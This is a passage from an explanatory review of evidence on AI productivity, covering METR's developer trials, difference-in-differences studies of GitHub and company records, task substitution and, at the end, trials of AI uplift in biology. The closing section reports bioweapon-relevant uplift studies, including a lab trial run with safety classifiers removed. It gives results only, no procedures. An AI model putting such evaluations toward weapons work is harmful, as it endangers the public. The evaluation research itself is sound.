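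The assumption could fail in several ways in METR's trial. Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, so they could have saved the no-AI tasks for when they were fresh. Some used a different code editor when AI was forbidden, and might have been faster in the editor they knew better. Being allowed to use AI could also have led developers to attempt a bigger version of a task, even if they then sent few prompts. Becker and colleagues found 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on the AI-allowed tasks, though some of the increase may be wordier code.

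The researchers checked some of these possibilities. Among developers who used similar editors in both conditions, tasks still took 24% longer with AI, and developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed less than the others. The 19% figure measures the effect of permission to use AI, by whatever route, so the exclusion assumption is needed only to convert that figure into an effect of use.

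The estimate also depends on how dose is measured. If the measure is the number of prompts, autocomplete, a better model or more careful prompts can improve the outcome without changing the dose. The calculation then attributes that improvement to the number of prompts. Estimates based on prompts and on hours can both be precise but wrong.

If the offer of AI affects outcomes other than through use, the error in the estimated effect of use is largest when the offer hardly changes use, because the calculation divides by the change in use. If being in METR's AI condition had changed times by 1% for some reason other than AI use, the estimate would be off by about 1.3 percentage points. In the Microsoft trial of Copilot, 8.5% of developers with access had signed up after two weeks, so a 1% change in output at that stage for some other reason would have shifted the estimate by about 12 points.

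Another approach avoids the assumption by sorting people or tasks by expected use, based only on information from before the assignment. The sorting is the same in both groups, so each comparison stays randomized. METR's forecasts allow something close to this, because developers predicted how much time AI would save on each task before it was randomly assigned. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown was larger where they expected smaller savings. This is still a subgroup result from a small trial, and the forecasts measure expected benefit, not the amount of use.

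## What company and repository records show as use rises

Software companies and code-hosting sites keep years of records on thousands of people's work. Nobody assigned the AI at random, and people chose how much to use it, but the records let researchers compare each person's work before and after they had AI. A usage log from a short trial doesn't allow that comparison.

### Before and after adoption

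The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose developers who adopt an AI tool go from 10 pull requests a month to 14, while developers who don't adopt it go from 8 to 9. Some of the adopters' increase may come from changes that affected everybody, such as a busier season. Subtracting the non-adopters' increase of 1 from the adopters' increase of 4 leaves an estimated effect of 3 pull requests a month.

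The comparison relies on parallel trends, the assumption that the two groups' output would have changed by the same amount without AI, even if they started at different levels. Researchers check this by comparing the groups' trends in the months before adoption, because adopters who were already improving faster would probably have kept doing so. Similar earlier trends support the assumption, but they can't rule out that something else changed in the month of adoption, such as a big project that led the developer to install the tool.

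People also adopt at different times. If the analysis compares late adopters with early adopters whose gains are still growing, it subtracts that growth from the late adopters' gains. Newer methods avoid this by comparing adopters only with people who have not yet adopted.

### When people use different amounts

Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021) showed in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* that estimating dose-response requires a stronger assumption than parallel trends. Suppose monthly pull requests rise by 1 among non-users, by 3 among people who use AI for one hour a day, and by 7 among people who use it for three. If parallel trends hold, AI added 2 pull requests for the light users and 6 for the heavy users. Parallel trends alone don't justify concluding that two more hours a day would add 4.

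That would be true if the heavy users would also have gained 2 from a single hour. But perhaps their work suits AI better, and one hour would have given them 5. The difference between the groups then splits into two parts:

6 − 2 = (6 − 5) + (5 − 2)

The two extra hours added only 1 pull request. The other 3 come from selection bias, because the heavy users would have gained more than light users from any amount of AI.

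Callaway and colleagues call the extra assumption strong parallel trends. Roughly, it means that people who chose different doses would, on average, have responded the same way to the same dose. Researchers can't test this with trends from before adoption, because nobody was using AI then. The assumption is also likely to fail when people know what works for them. If everyone used AI until more of it would stop helping, an extra hour would help nobody, but heavy users could still show the largest gains.

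### AI-written code on GitHub

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, measured the dose as the share of a developer's code that AI wrote. To detect AI-written code, they trained a classifier on pairs of Python functions. One language model described a human-written function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. They applied the classifier to public code on GitHub and compared each developer's output across quarters, after removing changes common to all developers.

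*Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science* in 2026, covers 160,097 developers and more than 30 million commits (saved sets of changes). It estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and raised quarterly output by 3.6%. The 2025 preprint estimated the increase at 2.4%.

The classifier's errors probably make this estimate too low, since random errors in measuring a dose usually make its relationship with the outcome look weaker. Daniotti and colleagues also checked the years before AI coding tools existed, when any code classified as AI-written had to be a false positive. The measured AI share did not predict output in those years, so the classifier was probably not just detecting the style of productive programmers. But developers may still use more AI in quarters when their work is easy, and the researchers say their design is not optimised for identifying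 causal effects.

In the preprint, people who had just joined GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, compared with 28% for the most experienced users. Yet the published version finds that the gains seem to go to experienced developers. If so, the two groups respond differently to the same dose, and the strong parallel trends assumption fails. A simple comparison of heavy and light users would then compare newcomers who gain little with veterans who gain more, which could make AI look useless. Following the same developer over time avoids this mistake.

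### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Logs from Cursor and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded when each developer started using AI and how much code it wrote.

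Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That ratio includes everything else that changed at the company. After comparing developers with their colleagues in the same month, He and colleagues put the increase associated with AI at 1.46 times. Their formula has one term for starting to use AI and another for accumulated use:

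log(pull requests) = developer + month + 0.11·AI + 0.025·log(1 + L)

AI is 1 in months when the developer used AI, and L is the number of lines AI had written for them by the end of the previous month. The "developer" and "month" terms are separate constants for each person and calendar month. Starting to use AI is associated with about 12% more pull requests. Accumulated use accounts for the rest of the increase, about 70% of the total on the log scale.

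He and colleagues treat the accumulated-use term as an association, because productive developers also accumulate AI-written code faster. Most of their main estimate therefore comes from this term, which is less secure than the rest. The logarithm also makes the dose-response curve very flat at high doses. Doubling L is associated with only 1.7% more pull requests, and the first thousand lines account for nearly two thirds of the term's contribution at the April 2026 usage level. A second jump soon after adoption could therefore appear in this formula as a gain that builds with practice.

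When the researchers instead estimated a single average effect of adoption, the result depended heavily on the comparison. The estimate was 42% with one adjustment for the period after the order, 22% with an adjustment for every calendar month, and 14% or 18% with two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted. Neither of the last two estimates was significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a growing effect because they treat a company-wide surge in early 2026 as a calendar effect rather than an effect of AI. They may be right, but the records cannot show whether AI caused the surge. A moderate benefit from AI seems likely, but the evidence that AI caused a doubling is much weaker.

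The quarter of developers who used AI most pulled away from the others after adoption, although all the groups had flat trends beforehand. Callaway and colleagues warn about this situation. The flat trends support comparing each group with non-users, but they don't show that light users would have matched heavy users by using more AI. In their paper, He and colleagues call these curves descriptive. Spending gives another reason to doubt a simple dose-response. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold.

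Unlike Daniotti and colleagues, He and colleagues found no clear advantage for senior staff. Estimated gains ranged from 27% to 42% across the four engineering grades, with no significant differences between them. The age of the code mattered more. Adoption was associated with 44% more pull requests in repositories (project folders) created since 2022 and 12% more in older ones, a statistically significant difference.

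A company that rewards pull requests may get more of them without getting more done. He and colleagues found little sign that developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests. But AI may write longer code, and merged pull requests also became harder to compare over time, because the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21% as automated review expanded. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though it would miss slower damage.

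### From lines of code to released software

Pull requests are an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to releases, which are packaged, numbered versions of software. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been active on the same date a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in 2025 might have been using AI privately.

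The table shows their estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The autocomplete users adopted GitHub Copilot in 2022. The supervised agents, which edit code while the developer watches, date from 2025.

| Outcome | Increase with autocomplete | Increase with supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
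| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues report headline figures of 180% more commits and 30% more releases. They got these figures by adding up the effects of successive kinds of tool, and the commit figure includes commits by agents that work unsupervised. They estimated the effects on different groups of developers, and for autocomplete in a different year, so no single group showed the whole increase.

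Plotting AI use against lines of code would therefore show a dramatic dose-response, but only a modest one against releases. Part of the difference may be inflation, from wordier code or from splitting the same work into more commits. Demirer and colleagues found that lines per commit did not fall, so smaller commits probably don't explain the increase in commits.

Bottlenecks are the other explanation. People still have to review code, test it and decide what to ship. Demirer and colleagues describe each stage as combining the output of the previous stage with human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor of A and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

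(0.75·A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

With autocomplete, lines of code grew by a factor of 3.28. The formula then gives growth factors of 1.54 for files, 1.30 for commits and, three stages later, 1.09 for releases, close to the measured 1.10. Under the formula, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59%. The close fit is weak evidence for the theory because the researchers chose the formula's two parameters to match these five later stages.

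The comparison between commits and releases is also flawed because the researchers measured changes relative to each developer's earlier output, so they had to drop anyone with no releases before adoption. For Claude Code, that left 2,800 adopters in the analysis of releases and 17,346 in the analysis of commits. The release analysis therefore misses people who published their first release because of AI. The remaining developers may also have been more active, and active developers had smaller percentage gains in commits. Demirer and colleagues report that effects shrink towards the later stages at all levels of earlier activity, so any difference in activity probably explains only part of the pattern.

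Their percentages are also averages across people, not changes in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. With autocomplete, the least active quarter of developers gained 85%, which is less than one extra commit a week, while the most active quarter gained 21%, which is about five extra commits a week.

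App store data suggest a further bottleneck. Before coding agents became widespread, between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month. In April 2026, about 100,000 came out, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may have too little time and attention to find the good ones.

The two teams also disagree about why gains grow after adoption. Demirer and colleagues think better models are the main reason, while He and colleagues attribute most of the gain to accumulated use. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits fell, levelled off for several months, and then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Early users of Copilot autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the study, showed no such rise. This favours better models as the explanation,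 although autocomplete users may also have less to learn. He and colleagues could not separate the effects of better models and accumulated use in their data. When they tested a fictitious model release dated August 2025, its apparent effect was as large as those of the real releases.

### Time savings estimated from transcripts

In February 2026, METR published an estimate of time savings based on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. METR divided this by the time the staff member had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. The time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person.

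The author calls these figures a soft upper bound on uplift, partly because staff used AI for some jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In a check of eight pull requests, such jobs made up about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI. The language model also tended to estimate longer times than people did, and its estimates assumed a general engineer, whereas METR's staff often do tasks in which they specialise. Time spent reading the AI's output may also be left out if nobody typed for ten minutes.

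The transcripts also cover only part of the working day. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and spends another four in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall. The bound is "soft" because the staff might have gained more from AI tools that the transcripts don't cover, though the author thinks this unlikely.

Time savings were larger on days when people ran more agents at once. The person with the largest savings averaged at least 2.3 main agents, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. This gradient is partly built into the measure, which counts ten minutes spent supervising three agents as ten minutes of time but includes the work of all three as output. The saving is real if the work was worth doing, but people may run extra agents when they have many low-value tasks. The author notes that METR's 2025 trial had developers work on one task at a time, so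 it could have missed gains from running agents in parallel.

### Checks on an observational gradient

Following the same person over time controls for stable differences in skill and diligence, but not for other changes from week to week. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) tried to account for these changes by adjusting for time spent coding and browsing. They followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks and measured the dose as the weekly number of Copilot suggestions, prompts and acceptances. Compared with weeks when they didn't use Copilot, engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of low use, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 41% more in weeks of high use.

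Heilman and colleagues then looked for the same pattern where Copilot could not have caused it. Using AI in programs such as Word and Excel had almost no relationship with pull requests, so general enthusiasm for AI is an unlikely explanation. An engineer's use of Copilot predicted only 1–2% more pull requests from teammates, which is evidence against shared deadlines as the explanation. Copilot use in the previous or following week did not predict higher output. The researchers acknowledge that none of these tests can detect a week in which the engineer had easier code to write.

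Their adjustment for coding time may also create part of the gradient. In their formula, each extra hour of coding multiplies expected pull requests by the same factor, so predicted output accelerates as hours rise. In their data, output flattens instead. The formula therefore predicts too many pull requests in weeks with very little coding, when people probably use Copilot least, and the shortfall can look like an effect of not using it. It also predicts too many in weeks with a great deal of coding, which could explain why the gradient levels off at high use.

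Demirer and colleagues used other tools as a check. Developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, were still making about 23% more commits 21 to 30 weeks later. Docker may have helped them, but people also adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Even if this timing explained the whole 23%, most of the 109% increase with supervised agents would remain.

Demirer and colleagues also compared their 36% estimate for autocomplete with the 26% increase in the randomized trials by Cui and colleagues. But those trials counted pull requests, for which they estimated an increase of only 11%. The trials' wide interval includes both 11% and 36%, so the agreement is not very informative.

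A gradient is more believable when AI can't easily inflate the outcome, such as working features that customers use or tasks defined before anybody knew who would have AI. It helps even more if somebody other than the user decided when access began. If a company introduces a tool office by office, a developer's workload that month doesn't determine when they get access. Daniotti and colleagues cite two studies of Copilot's staggered roll-out, in which access raised merged pull requests by about 6% and commits by 5.5%. Because these studies measure access to an early tool, the effects should be smaller than those of heavy use of a modern agent.

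The order of a roll-out must also be unrelated to who is likely to benefit, which is doubtful when managers start with the most promising teams. Researchers can learn little about dose from a roll-out that only switches access on. To learn whether heavier use helps, a company could raise spending limits on different dates in different offices, then compare everyone in those offices, including people who never reach the new limit.

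## Task type, and the tasks and people missing from trials

The same person using the same tool can save hours on one task and lose time on another, so a trial's average effect depends on which tasks it includes. Developers who take part in trials have begun to leave out the tasks where they expect AI to help most, and some of the most enthusiastic AI users no longer take part.

### Familiar work and expected savings

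In METR's early-2025 trial, Becker and colleagues found that AI appeared to slow developers more on kinds of task they said they already knew well. The slowdown also looked larger on tasks they rated as needing no documentation or web searches. The second result adds little independent support, because experts at a kind of task rarely need to look anything up, and both ratings cover only the later half of the tasks.

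The developers' own accounts fit the pattern. One had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares code) and thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned from Cursor about a helper function in their own project. But a developer who maintained a specialised part of a project said there was "no way agent mode can do better than me". AI seems to have helped mainly by supplying knowledge the developer lacked. Developers who already had that knowledge still had to check what the AI produced. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Becker and colleagues warn that they often asked pointed questions to follow up their early hypotheses, which may have shaped the developers' answers.

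Developers' forecasts were wrong about the average effect but roughly right about which tasks suited AI better, since AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they had expected the largest savings. Some people are more optimistic about AI on every task, so Becker and colleagues also looked at how the effect varied among each developer's own tasks.

### A task chosen to defeat the AI

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly gave some of them access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks judged to be within the model's abilities, such as proposing and marketing a new product, consultants with AI worked about 25% faster and produced better work. On a business case chosen because it was beyond those abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach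 the correct answer.

The experiment is good evidence that AI can make skilled people worse at a task, at least with a 2023 model. It doesn't show how often that happens in consulting, because the researchers picked the difficult case on purpose. The estimate for that case is fairly precise because hundreds of consultants took part, but another case beyond GPT-4's abilities might have given a very different result. An average over all the tasks would be even less informative, since it would depend on how many of each kind the researchers chose to include.

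### Why forecasts are a fair way to sort tasks

AI can't have changed a forecast made before the coin flip, so the forecast is a fair way to sort tasks. The tasks with a high forecast saving and the tasks with a low one therefore each form a small randomized trial.

Sorting tasks by what happened during them can mislead, even when the measure looks harmless. Suppose four tasks take 50, 70, 90 and 110 minutes without AI, and a tool cuts each by 20%, to 40, 56, 72 and 88 minutes. An analyst counts any task that took less than an hour as short. Without AI, only the 50-minute task is short. With AI, two tasks are short and they average 48 minutes, so AI seems to save 4% on short tasks. The long tasks average 90 minutes without AI and 80 with it, an apparent saving of 11%. Both figures are far below the true 20% because AI moved the 70-minute task into the short group, which raised both groups'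 averages. Sorting by forecast length would have given 20% for both.

Developers' opinions after finishing a task have the same flaw. Someone who finishes quickly with AI will tend to say that the task suited AI, and there is no comparable opinion about tasks done without it. Becker and colleagues collected the ratings of outside help before randomization. For familiarity, they say only that developers gave their ratings before completing each task, which is slightly less reassuring because those ratings could have come after randomization.

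The comparison can be fair even if the forecasts are inaccurate. If developers had guessed at random, AI's true effect would be the same at every level of forecast saving, and the analyst would learn nothing. But expecting a large saving may help produce one, for instance by making people take more care over their prompts. The pattern in METR's trial could therefore reflect developers' expectations as well as differences between tasks.

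### METR's late-2025 trial

By August 2025, many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) began a second trial that month with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The 47 new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. The trial collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

METR estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning developers and 4% less for new recruits, but both intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial.

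More developers refused to join METR's second trial than its first, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Nobody had raised this during recruitment for the first trial, but afterwards one participant said they would probably not join another such study. Between 30% and 50% of the developers in the second trial told METR that they had kept some tasks out of it because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks.

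METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. A developer who did such a task by hand would earn an extra $900 at the new rate, compared with $2,700 at the old one, which more people might have accepted. Based on interviews and surveys, METR thought people refused mainly because they expected more from AI. That is plausible, but the pay and the tools changed together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

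Developers also found it harder to record their time. Many worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. Recording the whole wait makes AI look too slow, and leaving out the minutes spent checking on the agent makes it look too fast. Some said the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. The time saved understates the benefit if people used AI to write tests they would otherwise have skipped, and overstates it if they accepted worse code.

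### How the missing tasks bias the estimate

Withholding a task before the random draw causes a different problem from abandoning it afterwards. A withheld task never enters the trial, so the comparison among the remaining tasks is still fair, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work.

A hypothetical developer has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, cutting the total from 20 hours to 14, or by 30%. The developer dreads doing the four tasks where AI helps most by hand, and submits only one of them to a trial, along with the other six. These seven tasks would take 14 hours without AI and 11.6 with it, so the trial correctly finds a saving of 17% for those tasks.

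The gap widens when people are missing from the trial too. Suppose two thirds of developers are like this one, and the rest would save 60% across all their work but refuse to join. If everyone has the same amount of work, AI saves 40% on average, but the trial's estimate is still 17%. Recruiting more willing developers would only narrow the confidence interval around 17%, because the interval reflects chance variation, not the bias from leaving out those who refused.

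Abandoned tasks distort the estimate more than withheld ones, because they make the two groups different. In another imaginary trial, developers withhold no tasks. Half the tasks take one hour without AI and half take four, and AI saves a quarter of the time on all of them, so the average falls from 150 minutes to 112.5. If developers give up on half of the long tasks when they can't use AI, the no-AI tasks they finish average 120 minutes, and the apparent saving shrinks to 6%. If they give up on three quarters of the long ones, the no-AI average drops to 96 minutes, and AI seems to make work take 17% longer.

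METR's regression would correct part of this error because it adjusts for how long the developer expected each task to take. It can't adjust for tasks that turned out harder than expected, and people are probably most likely to abandon those.

Abandoned tasks were a minor problem in the early-2025 trial. Three developers left seven no-AI tasks unfinished, and four left six AI-allowed tasks unfinished. Among developers who finished everything they had committed to, Becker and colleagues still found a 21% slowdown. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, including 11 because they were too hard. After reviewing these tasks and asking about them, the researchers concluded that the rules on AI were not the reason.

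That trial deliberately left out some work. METR asked developers to break up any task that would take more than two hours, and one developer said that the tasks were typical of their work but came from "the small end". Reviewing other people's code and discussing designs did not count as tasks. Nobody knows which way these choices biased the result, because both the AI and the developers probably did better on small, well-defined tasks than they would have on large ones.

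METR thinks its late-2025 estimates are probably too low. This depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI speeds up, since withholding other tasks would not lower the estimates. Developers' forecasts in the first trial suggest that they can roughly do this. The true saving was therefore probably larger than the estimates, but how much larger is unknown because nobody measured the missing tasks.

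### An independent re-analysis

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to look for variation that would make selection important. TFD fitted a regression like METR's to the whole sample and found that tasks took 6% less time with AI.

TFD then divided the tasks by how much time developers had expected AI to save. Tasks with a forecast saving of at least 60 minutes took 12% less time with AI, and the others took 5% less. The direction of this difference fits METR's explanation, but TFD chose the cut-off after trying several, and reports that cut-offs favouring larger forecast savings gave larger differences. The gap between 5% and 12% is therefore probably an overestimate.

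The gap is also small compared with the uncertainty. TFD gives no intervals, but METR's published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.058 on the log scale for the whole sample. If the 60-minute cut-off had split the tasks evenly, the difference between the two effects would have a standard error of about 0.115, which is larger than the observed difference of 0.077. An uneven split would make the standard error even larger.

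A cut-off in minutes also sorts tasks partly by length. A ten-hour task with an expected saving of 10% reaches the 60-minute cut-off, while a one-hour task with an expected saving of 50% doesn't. Becker and colleagues avoided this in the first trial by sorting tasks by the percentage saving.

TFD used a hierarchical model to compare developers. It estimated an average saving of 7%, and a saving of 25% for the developer who gained most. This 25% is more believable than the raw 25% saving for one developer in the first trial, because the model has already pulled it towards the average, but it is still the highest of 57 uncertain estimates.

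TFD made a rough correction for selection by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. It assumed that the missing tasks had effects larger by the gap between 5% and 12%, which raises the overall saving from 6% to about 10%. It also assumed that the missing developers all resembled the one who gained most, whose saving rises to about 28% after the same adjustment for tasks. The average of 10% and 28% is roughly the 20% that TFD reports.

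TFD deliberately leaned towards large savings and says that none of its numbers is a best guess. Its assumption that every absent developer matches the most successful one present is extreme, but its assumption about tasks may be too cautious. If a task takes two hours with AI and 20 without it, AI saves 90% of the time, and a sample can't show how common such tasks are if people withhold them from it. The 20% figure shows that plausible selection could hide a substantial benefit, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

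### When AI changes which tasks people do

Even outside a trial, people move towards tasks that AI makes faster, which economists call substitution. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) imagines someone who spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand, and who therefore seems to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day.

With AI, this person spends five minutes of the day on the literature review and 475 minutes on other work. Without AI, the review alone would take 480 minutes and all the work would take 955, so AI has nearly doubled productivity on the new mix of tasks. But before AI, this person never did literature reviews and spent all 480 minutes on other work. AI doesn't speed up that work, so productivity measured on the old mix hasn't changed.

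The increase in value is somewhere in between. If the review is worth as much as 30 minutes of other work, the new day is worth 475 + 30 = 505 minutes of the old kind, an increase of 5%. A sensible person wouldn't do the review if it were worth less than five minutes of other work, and would already have been doing it by hand if it were worth more than eight hours. The old and new mixes still set the lower and upper limits, but here the limits are too far apart to be much use.

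Statisticians who measure inflation have the same difficulty. They can price the goods people bought last year or the goods they buy now, and the two differ because shoppers switch to whatever has become cheaper. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) traces the inequalities to Konüs's 1924 work on price indices. METR uses the term "Cadillac task", after the luxury car, for something people do only because AI has made it quick. A programmer whose agent can finish a week-long project overnight may start many such projects, and the hours they would have taken by hand are a poor measure of their worth.

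METR warns that the order can reverse if people misjudge where AI helps them, or if they use it now because they hope to get better at it. The boundaries between tasks are also partly subjective, so two analysts could divide the same day differently.

### Time shares before and after AI

Surveys often ask what share of people's work AI speeds up, and by how much. To turn the answers into a gain in output, an analyst also needs to know how people reallocate their time. Cunningham gives this formula:

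output with AI / output without AI = ((1 − s) + s·β^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1))

Here s is the share of time that the task took before AI, and β is how many times faster AI makes it. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily people shift towards a task that has become faster. When ε is 0, people need the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, so they finish the fast task sooner and put the spare time into the slow one. When ε is 1, they divide their time as before. When it is higher, they spend more time on the faster task. (At exactly 1 the formula divides by zero, but as ε approaches 1 the ratio approaches β^s.)

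The table gives the increase in output when AI makes a task five times faster:

| Elasticity | Time spent on the faster task | Gain if it took 10% of time before AI | Gain if it takes 10% of time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls | 8.7% | 40% |
| 1 | Stays the same | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | Rises | 40% | 8.7% |

An employee who reports that AI makes a tenth of their work five times faster could therefore be describing a gain of 9% or 40%, depending on whether they mean a tenth of their day before AI or a tenth of their day now, and on what they did with the time they saved. It helps to know the task's share of the day both before and after. If it grew from about 2% to 10%, for instance, the formula implies an elasticity of 2 and a gain of 8.7%.

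Cunningham guesses that people mostly use language models for things they wouldn't otherwise have spent time on, such as extra fact-checking and charts. But a single elasticity may not describe a large change well. If gold became very cheap, people would start making things from it that they now make from steel, and nobody could predict that demand from how they buy gold at today's price.

Broad task categories can hide substitution too. Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic estimated in 2025 that Claude could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for tasks making up around 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that Claude cut the time for those tasks by 80%. The task categories came from an official US list of occupational tasks written without reference to AI, so the estimate should be a lower bound for the reasons above.

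METR argues that the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because people choose which jobs within a category to give to Claude. For example, a translator might have nine hours of contracts that AI can't help with and one hour of short emails that it helps translate five times faster. Claude's records would contain only the emails and show an 80% saving on "translation", but the translator would have saved 48 minutes out of ten hours, or 8%.

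Estimates based on finished work tend to be too high because they count the mix of tasks people do once they have AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used language models to estimate how long engineers' output would have taken without AI. It treats the implied uplift as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. The same caution applies to the estimates from Claude Code transcripts in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026).

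Substitution also makes successive trials hard to compare. Most developers in METR's first trial had planned their projects without relying much on AI. In later trials, developers choose tasks with AI in mind. Suppose a tool halves the time spent writing code and doesn't affect other work. If code would take up half of a developer's hours without the tool, the tool saves 25% of the total time. If that share rose to three quarters a year later, a new trial would show a saving of 37.5% with the same tool.

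In METR's late-2025 trial, some developers said that agents had led them to attempt different kinds of tasks, ones better suited to AI. This would raise the measured time saving above the saving on their old work. Developers also withheld some tasks from the trial, which would lower the measured saving. These biases partly cancel, but by an unknown amount, so the change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% saving among returning developers reflects both better tools and a different set of tasks.

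To measure substitution directly, Cunningham suggests asking people to list all their possible tasks and mark which ones they would do with AI and which without it. Cunningham also suggests making each task take slightly longer, for example by adding five minutes of CAPTCHA puzzles. If somebody gives up a literature review because it now takes ten minutes instead of five, it was worth less to them than ten minutes of other work, however long it would have taken by hand.

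## Trials of AI help in biology

Researchers have tested whether AI helps people answer written biology questions, write attack plans and do laboratory work. AI helped novices a great deal on written questions, but its benefit in the laboratory was small or uncertain. The difference matters to governments and AI developers because making a biological weapon takes laboratory work as well as knowledge.

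The earliest controlled studies compared written plans. RAND, an American policy research organisation, had 15 teams plan a hypothetical biological attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta and colleagues report that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). However, with so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large difference, and the models dated from summer 2023. In early 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic later found in trials of its own models a notable gain in planning how to acquire biological weapons. This contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues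 note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026).

### Active Site's laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of physical laboratory work, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally stop dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment.

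Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks without human help. Together, the tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The main outcome, which Active Site had registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

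| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with internet and AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 of 76 (77.6%) | 63 of 77 (81.8%) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 of 76 (18.4%) | 12 of 77 (15.6%) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 9 of 76 (11.8%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 8 of 77 (10.4%) | 0.29 |
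| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.76 |

The risk ratio for the core tasks is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, AI would have appeared to help.

The p-values are one-sided, so only results in AI's favour count as evidence of an effect. Active Site chose this test in advance because it wanted to know whether AI helps. Most other studies in this field use a two-sided test, which would give a p-value of about 0.1 for cell culture.

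People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (interval 1 to 11 days), counting those who never succeeded as having taken the whole period. But participants chose which tasks to work on, so the AI group may have succeeded sooner partly because they worked on cell culture for longer.

### When almost nobody finishes

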